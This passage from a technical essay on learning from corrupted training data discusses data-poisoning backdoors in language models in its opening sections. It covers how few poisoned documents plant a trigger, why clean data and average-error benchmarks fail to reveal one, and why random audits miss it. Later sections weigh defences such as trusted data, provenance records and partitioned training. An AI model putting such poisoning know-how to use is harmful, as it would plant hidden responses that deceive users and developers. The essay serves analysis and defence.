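*SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. A run counted as successful if the model gave the planted response at least 90 per cent of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number matters more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, compared with a hundred in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The threshold is about ten times higher than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the number needed depends on the model, the response and the training method.

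*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the claim. It describes a model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned a certain name. Trained on those examples alone, the model never did so. As the researchers added clean examples, up to 100,000, the rate of German answers to such prompts rose from 0 to 72 per cent, and in a second model it rose from 0 to 98.7 per cent. The longer training that came with more data does not explain the increase.

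So the number of poisoned examples does not determine the outcome on its own either. In these experiments, clean data made the backdoor work rather than weakening it. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### Average error and planted responses

In the PAC model, more honest data lowers the noise rate and can only help. The backdoor results don't contradict this, because the PAC criterion measures the average error on D, and a backdoor barely affects that average. Let p be the probability that an input from D contains the trigger. If the model's error is e₁ on other inputs and e₂ on inputs with the trigger, its average error is

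(1 − p)·e₁ + p·e₂.

Suppose that e₁ is 2 per cent and that one input in a million contains the trigger. Even if the backdoor gives an attacker who types the trigger the planted response every time, so that e₂ is 100 per cent, the average error rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.0001 per cent, a change too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

The ε/(1 + ε) theorem therefore does not predict the backdoor results. At a malicious noise rate of 0.00016 per cent, it rules out only guarantees of an average error below about 0.00016 per cent, which is far stricter than anyone demands of a language model. It does not address how the model treats inputs that D almost never produces, and it gives no reason to expect the outcome to depend on the number of malicious documents instead of their share.

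Backdoors are possible because the adversary can use examples that have zero probability under the true distribution. Memorising such examples does no harm until an attacker presents one at test time. If nobody at the checkpoint ever wears a green hat, and the adversary adds 250 false records of smugglers in green hats, all labelled "innocent", a smuggler can later get through by wearing one.

This also suggests why clean data gives so little protection. None of the clean records includes a green hat, so adding a million more would not offset the 250 false ones. Random label errors, by contrast, occur on the same kinds of instance as correct labels, which can offset them.

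PAC learning rules out this situation by assuming that the training and test data come from the same distribution D. If real users of the 13-billion-parameter model typed the trigger in one prompt in a thousand, then under this assumption about one honest training document in a thousand would also contain it. The training text amounts to about 155 million documents of the poisoned documents' average length, so about 155,000 honest documents would show the normal continuation after the trigger, against 250 poisoned ones. A backdoor avoids being outnumbered in this way because the attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in the honest data and then decides when to use it.

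*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the memorization capacity of a class of rules as, roughly, the number of sets irrelevant to D that a rule can memorise while still classifying D correctly. For example, an official whose rules can mention only luggage weight has no capacity to make an exception for green hats, while an official who may use any rule can make many such exceptions. The paper proves that if this capacity is zero for the inputs an attacker could produce, a backdoor attack cannot succeed under its definition. If the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. Large neural networks can fit even random labels on images of white noise, so they presumably have a lot of spare capacity.

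The theorem shows when a backdoor can exist, but not how many examples a network needs to learn it. In the simplest version of the checkpoint, one false record would be enough for an official who memorises everything. The language models, however, needed more than 100 documents, and 250 were enough. That threshold must depend on how networks train, which neither this theorem nor the PAC limits describe.

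In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) look for such an explanation in a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of normally distributed data. An attacker shifts a fraction π of one class in a fixed direction, the trigger, and gives these examples the wrong label. Accuracy on clean data then changes only by order π², so poisoning one example in a thousand changes it by about a millionth, up to a constant factor.

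The trigger strength an attacker needs depends on what the neuron can learn. If the neuron can only weigh its inputs, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction. If it can also respond to the square of one particular combination of inputs, and that combination matches the trigger, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Reducing π by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times. Networks trained on simple image tasks showed a difference in the same direction.

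Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but their formula doesn't support that claim. For a trigger of fixed strength, it requires a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, so the number would have to grow in proportion to the data. In the language-model experiments, the trigger stayed the same while the fraction fell by a factor of 22. The analysis explains more convincingly why a backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

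### Why the two results are hard to compare

The finding that networks tolerate 89 per cent wrong labels and the finding that they do not tolerate 0.00016 per cent altered text rest on different measures. The first is about average accuracy on ordinary images, and the second is about the response to one phrase. Measured by average accuracy, the poisoned language models also tolerated the altered documents very well. Rolnick and colleagues did not look for unusual inputs on which their networks had learned something harmful.

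The tasks and the errors also differ. One set of experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and the other used models that generate text. The random labels contradicted each other, while the poisoned documents all trained the model to give the same response. If the labels on Rolnick and colleagues' white-noise images had all been "dog", the networks might well have learned to classify white noise as a dog, and their accuracy on real photographs might still not have dropped.

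A fair test would train the same network on the same task with the same number of corrupted examples, once with random labels and once with examples chosen by an adversary, and measure both average error and the response to rare inputs each time. None of the experiments described here does this, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the adversary's control over examples and how much comes from measuring harm differently.

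## How to judge a data set that may be corrupted

Someone with an actual data set usually doesn't know which noise model fits it. The limits from the earlier sections can still guide a decision if that person answers five questions in order:

1. What can cause errors, and can each cause change only labels or whole records?
2. Does chance pick the affected records, or can someone choose them?
3. What error ε is acceptable, and is average error the right thing to limit?
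4. What is the limit on the noise rate for that ε and that kind of error?
5. What is the largest share of records that could be corrupt, and is it below the limit?

The first two answers make a large difference. The table shows the different limits for three possible causes of error at the checkpoint when ε = 0.1 and the official uses a deterministic rule.

| Cause | Who picks the records | What may change | Limit |
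|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk sometimes ticks the wrong box | Chance | Label | 50% |
| A faulty line replaces some records unpredictably | Chance | Whole record | 9.1% |
| An insider edits the finished file | The insider | Label or whole record | 5% |

If the cause of the errors is unknown, it is safest to assume the lowest limit that could apply. Blanc and colleagues describe benign noise as a process that affects all examples in the same way, which is a useful test for whether the first row applies. A clerk's tiredness passes this test if it lasts all day, but bribery fails because it affects only the records someone paid to change.

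Some non-malicious causes fail this test too. A patrol that misses most smugglers but seldom accuses innocent travellers has two error rates, one for each true class. Diochnos calls this class-conditional noise and notes that one of the rates may exceed one half, typically on condition that the two add up to less than one. Suppose 60 per cent of smugglers and 10 per cent of innocent travellers get the wrong label. A kind of traveller who smuggles is then labelled "smuggler" 40 per cent of the time, and an innocent kind 10 per cent of the time. An official who knows the two error rates can still tell the two kinds apart, but a minimum-disagreement learner would release everybody.

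The third question matters because the limits concern only average error. A model with low average error can still give a planted response to a rare trigger, and 250 documents were enough to plant such a response in the language-model experiments.

Judging a data set that may be corrupted requires an upper bound on the share of records that are corrupted. This bound has to come from hand checks or from knowledge of who supplied which records, because the records alone can establish only a lower bound. If the upper bound is below the limit for the target error rate ε, some learner can reach ε with enough data, although an efficient algorithm may tolerate much less corruption. If the upper bound is above the limit, the data may still be usable, but no learner can guarantee ε.

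### One error figure, two situations

Suppose the official fits the best rule in the class, finds that it contradicts 9 per cent of the records, and concludes that the data has 9 per cent noise, far below one half. This is the main mistake to avoid. At the checkpoint with travellers u and v, with ε = 0.1 and an error rate of 1/11, the best rule contradicts the same number of records under both kinds of noise. These are the average counts in 1,100 records:

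| Noise | Contradictions in all records | Among records of u | Among records of v | Can the official learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | 100 of 1,100 (9.1%) | 90 of 990 (9.1%) | 10 of 110 (9.1%) | Yes, with enough records |
| Malicious noise | 100 of 1,100 (9.1%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | No |

Counting the contradictions separately for each kind of traveller distinguishes the two cases here. With more than two kinds, the check becomes less reliable.

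If the groups are small, chance alone makes some of them look suspicious. Suppose the official divides 6,000 records into 1,000 groups of six, and the only errors are random flips at a rate of 9.1 per cent. About twelve of the groups will have at least half of their labels wrong.

Errors made without malice can also be more common in some places than in others. Decatur (1997), in *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction*, shows that a wide range of classes remains efficiently learnable when the rate of label noise differs between a fixed number of regions. A disagreement rate of 5 per cent in one region and 30 per cent in another therefore doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. It may still be a reason to change the algorithm. The paper finds that the core of several standard decision-tree methods is not robust even to uniform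 random flips, and proposes a modification. If a region's rate is near 50 per cent, the labels there don't help in choosing a rule, whatever the cause, so the official needs correct labels for that region from another source.

An adversary who can change enough labels can pass the check. Suppose that c₁ is true, so both u and v are smugglers, and an insider changes the labels on 100 of the 110 records of v and 90 of the 990 records of u. These 190 changes affect 17 per cent of the file. The file then looks the same as if c₂ were true and random noise had flipped 9.1 per cent of the labels. The rule that best fits the file is c₂, which contradicts 9.1 per cent of the records in each group, but it lets every v through and has a true error of 10 per cent.

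### A formal test of the noise

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, give the first efficient algorithm that tests whether a training set fits a noise model. It covers halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of normally distributed data, with Massart noise at a rate below one half by some fixed margin. The algorithm either rejects the data or accepts it and outputs a halfspace, with two guarantees that hold with high probability:

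- If the data fits the assumptions, the algorithm accepts it.
- If the algorithm accepts, its halfspace disagrees with the observed labels at a rate at most ε above that of the best halfspace, even if the assumptions are false.

Part of the test checks how often other halfspaces disagree with the learned one. In normally distributed data, the angle between two halfspaces determines how often they disagree, but checking this for every direction would take exponential time. The algorithm instead cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the learned boundary and compares simple averages in each strip with the values a normal distribution would give.

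The second guarantee concerns the labels the learner saw, which may be wrong. In the insider example, such a certificate would be valid for a rule that misjudges every v. The test is more useful for choosing an algorithm. The official can run the fast method first and, only if the test rejects the data, switch to a slower one that makes no assumption about the labels.

There is also a limit to what any fast test can detect. Goel and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this job when the noise rate is exactly one half. Some labels contain a pattern that a halfspace could partly predict, yet no fast algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses.

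### What the lowest disagreement rate reveals

If the official knows that the only errors are random flips, the lowest disagreement rate is a good estimate of η, the true rule's expected disagreement rate. For the class of about a million conjunctions, 88,000 records are enough to bring the lowest observed rate within one percentage point of η with 95 per cent confidence.

A learner often needs only an upper bound on η that is below one half. Diochnos explains a procedure by Angluin and Laird that finds one by trying the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each of which halves the remaining distance to one half. In round r, the learner does the following:

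1. Draw at least 2^(2r+3) · ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) new records.
2. Find the lowest disagreement rate of any hypothesis on these records.
3. If this rate is below the guess by more than 2^(−(r+2)), stop and output the guess. Otherwise, go on to the next guess.

Suppose the lowest rate is about 0.20 in every round. The first round uses about 580 records, and the learner can stop only if the rate is below 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, so it continues. The second round uses about 2,400 records and requires a rate below 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125, so the learner stops with an upper bound of 0.375.

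The margin in step 3 allows for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure never stops at a guess below the true rate. Diochnos also proves that the gap between the final bound and one half is at least a quarter of the gap between the true rate and one half. Using the bound instead of the true rate in the sample-size formula for random noise therefore multiplies the number of records required by at most 16.

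The estimate is valid only if the class contains the true rule. If the best rule in the class misclassifies 5 per cent of travellers and the noise rate is about 4.5 per cent, the disagreement rate is again 9.1 per cent, but noise accounts for only about half of it.

When the origin of the errors is unknown, the lowest disagreement rate gives a lower bound on the corrupted share. The true rule contradicts only corrupted records, so the best rule can't contradict more records than are corrupted. It can contradict far fewer, because it may agree with many of the false records. In the insider's file, the lower bound is 9.1 per cent and the actual share is 17 per cent. A neural network that has memorised all its poisoned examples disagrees with none of them.

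The estimate also does not show where the errors are, because it is an average over the whole file. It is the same whether contradictions occur in 9.1 per cent of the records throughout the file or in half of the records of v and none elsewhere.

### Many random flips and a few malicious errors

A data set can contain both careless labels throughout and a few records from a hostile contributor. *Learning in Hybrid Noise Environments Using Statistical Queries* (Decatur, 1995) defines a noise model for this case. Each record has some chance of having its label flipped at random and another, usually much smaller, chance that an adversary replaces it entirely. Decatur shows that learning is possible in this model and that the tolerable amount of one kind of noise falls smoothly as the amount of the other rises.

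The u and v checkpoint shows what the trade-off looks like with unlimited computing time. Let β be the probability that the adversary may replace a record, and let η be the probability that a label on any other record is flipped. On the records of v that the adversary does not replace, correct labels lead wrong ones by a share (1 − β)ε(1 − 2η) of all records. The adversary can cancel this lead when β is equal to it, which gives the limit

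β = ε(1 − 2η) / (1 + ε(1 − 2η)).

This is the ordinary malicious limit with ε(1 − 2η) in place of ε. Below it, a minimum-disagreement learner succeeds, by the same comparison of the true rule with a bad hypothesis as before. For ε = 0.1 the limits are:

| Random flips, η | Limit on malicious errors, β |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 1.0% |

A file with about 21 per cent errors can therefore be good enough for ε = 0.1 if random flips account for 20 percentage points and malicious errors for one. For the million conjunctions, about 14,400 records are enough at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 9,800 if the file contains only the random flips. But if 40 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, 3 per cent malicious errors are too many, though they would be tolerable in an otherwise clean file. The official therefore needs an upper bound for each kind of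 error, not just for the total.

Algorithms that learn from averages face a similar trade-off. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, simplify Kearns's correction of averages for random flips. Let a be the share of records that have some property, and let b be the share that would have it if every label were reversed. The corrected share is

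((1 − η)a − ηb) / (1 − 2η).

An adversary who corrupts a share β of the sample can move an uncorrected share by at most β. Correcting for random label flips at rate η means subtracting η from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2η. Each record then adds between −η and 1 − η to the numerator's average, so the adversary can move the corrected share by at most β/(1 − 2η). If an algorithm works as long as its averages are within τ of the truth, it can tolerate β up to about τ(1 − 2η), minus an allowance for sampling error. At η = 0.4, each malicious record can move an average five times as far as it could in a file without random flips.

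When η is unknown, Kearns's method tries many guesses for it. Aslam and Decatur reduce the number of guesses from the order of 1/(τ(1 − 2η_b)²) to (1/τ) · log(1/(1 − 2η_b)). With τ = 0.01 and η_b = 0.45, the number falls from 10,000 to about 230, ignoring constant factors.

Many algorithms don't need to estimate every average to the same absolute accuracy. To decide whether a condition belongs in a conjunction, the official only has to know whether smugglers fail it almost never or fairly often, so an estimate that is wrong by half its value is accurate enough. Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, uses this to learn conjunctions with k conditions while tolerating a malicious error rate of order ε/(k · log(1/ε)), when there are no random flips. This rate does not depend on the number of attributes, unlike the rate for Kearns and Li's greedy method.

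### How many records to check by hand

A random audit can supply the missing upper bound on the share of corrupt records. If that share is s and the checker always recognises a corrupt record, the probability that k random checks find none is (1 − s)^k. When 0.1 per cent of records are corrupt, the chance of finding none is 37 per cent after 1,000 checks and 5 per cent after 3,000.

If k randomly checked records are all clean, the official can be 95 per cent confident that the corrupted share is below about 3/k. The next table shows how many clean checks are needed for the same confidence that malicious errors are below the limit.

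| Target error ε | Limit on malicious errors | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 302 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

An audit that finds a few errors can still be reassuring. If 2 of 100 audited records are corrupt, the 95 per cent upper bound on the corruption rate is about 6.2 per cent. That is low enough for a target error of ε = 0.1 under malicious noise, but too high if an insider chose which records to corrupt.

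Auditing a random sample is impractical for the backdoors in language models. The 250 poisoned documents were among about 155 million, so a reader would need to check about 1.9 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

It is optimistic to assume that checkers recognise every corrupt record on sight. If 0.1 per cent of records are corrupt and checkers recognise only half of those they see, 3,000 checks will find no corruption 22 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent. Checkers may be unable to recognise an invented record of a plausible traveller without finding out whether that traveller existed.

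The official can also target the audit at the groups with the most contradictions. In the malicious file from the earlier table, half of the records of v are false, so five checks there find at least one false record 97 per cent of the time. Five random checks across the whole file do so only 38 per cent of the time. However, only a random audit gives an upper bound on the error rate of the whole file.

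### Trusted data, provenance and partitions

Three other safeguards give guarantees about different things.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What the official must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Small trusted data set | A limit on the finished rule's average error | The trusted records are correct and come from D |
| Provenance records | A limit on the corrupted share | The stated origins are genuine and the trusted sources are honest |
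| Training on separate partitions | One decision stays the same despite a certain number of corrupt records | No more than that number are corrupt |

A trusted data set is the most direct of the three, because the official can test the finished rule on it without knowing how the training data were corrupted. If a rule chosen beforehand judges all 29 travellers in a trusted set correctly, the official can be 95 per cent confident that the rule's error is below 0.1. The same confidence that the error is below 0.01 requires 299 travellers, all judged correctly.

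Trusted records can also show which rule is true when corrupted ones cannot. At the u and v checkpoint, a single correct label on v shows whether c₁ or c₂ is true, and 29 trusted records have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one v. No number of ordinary records could show this at a malicious error rate of 1/11. Trusted records can help even without labels. When η is 5 per cent, Blanc's 2026 method for nasty noise uses them to lower the error that a randomised rule can guarantee from 7.5 to 5 per cent. But a test on trusted data can easily miss a trigger. If one traveller in a million wears the green hat, the official needs about three million trusted records for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one who does.

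Provenance records show where each record came from. Suppose 40 stations each supply 2.5 per cent of the file. If all stations see the same mix of travellers, the honest stations' records still follow D, and the malicious limit of 9.1 per cent applies for ε = 0.1. The official can then tolerate three dishonest stations, which supply 7.5 per cent, but not four. If the mix differs between stations, the dishonest ones may be exactly those that v uses. The adversary then has some of the power of an insider who picks the records. Under the limit of 5 per cent, the official can safely tolerate only one dishonest station.

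An official who uses an efficient algorithm designed for one known distribution should also find out whether a dishonest source could have chosen which honest records to remove. Blanc and colleagues showed in 2025 that such an algorithm may tolerate far less of this kind of corruption, called nasty noise, than of malicious noise.

For the third safeguard, the official divides the records into partitions, trains a separate rule on each one and lets the rules vote on every traveller. The official must assign each record by a fixed calculation on its contents, so that adding or deleting one record affects only one partition. Suppose that 80 of 101 rules vote to arrest a traveller and 21 vote to release. An adversary who adds or deletes 29 records can change at most 29 votes, so arrest still wins by at least 51 to 50. Replacing a record can affect two partitions, so the decision is guaranteed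 to survive only 14 replacements.

This guarantee holds for any D and any type of noise, and it covers travellers with rare triggers. It doesn't show that the decision is correct, since the 80 rules may all be wrong for some other reason. Each rule is also trained on less data, so it may be less accurate.

A strict guarantee against 250 added documents would require at least 501 partitions even if all the models agreed, and each model would then learn from less than 0.2 per cent of the text. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that far fewer partitions might work in practice, because the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, and 100 were too few for the attack to succeed. With five partitions, each model would train on about 50 of the 250. This extrapolates from simple backdoors, however, and an attacker who knew about the partitions could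 plant 1,250 documents, so that each model trained on about 250.
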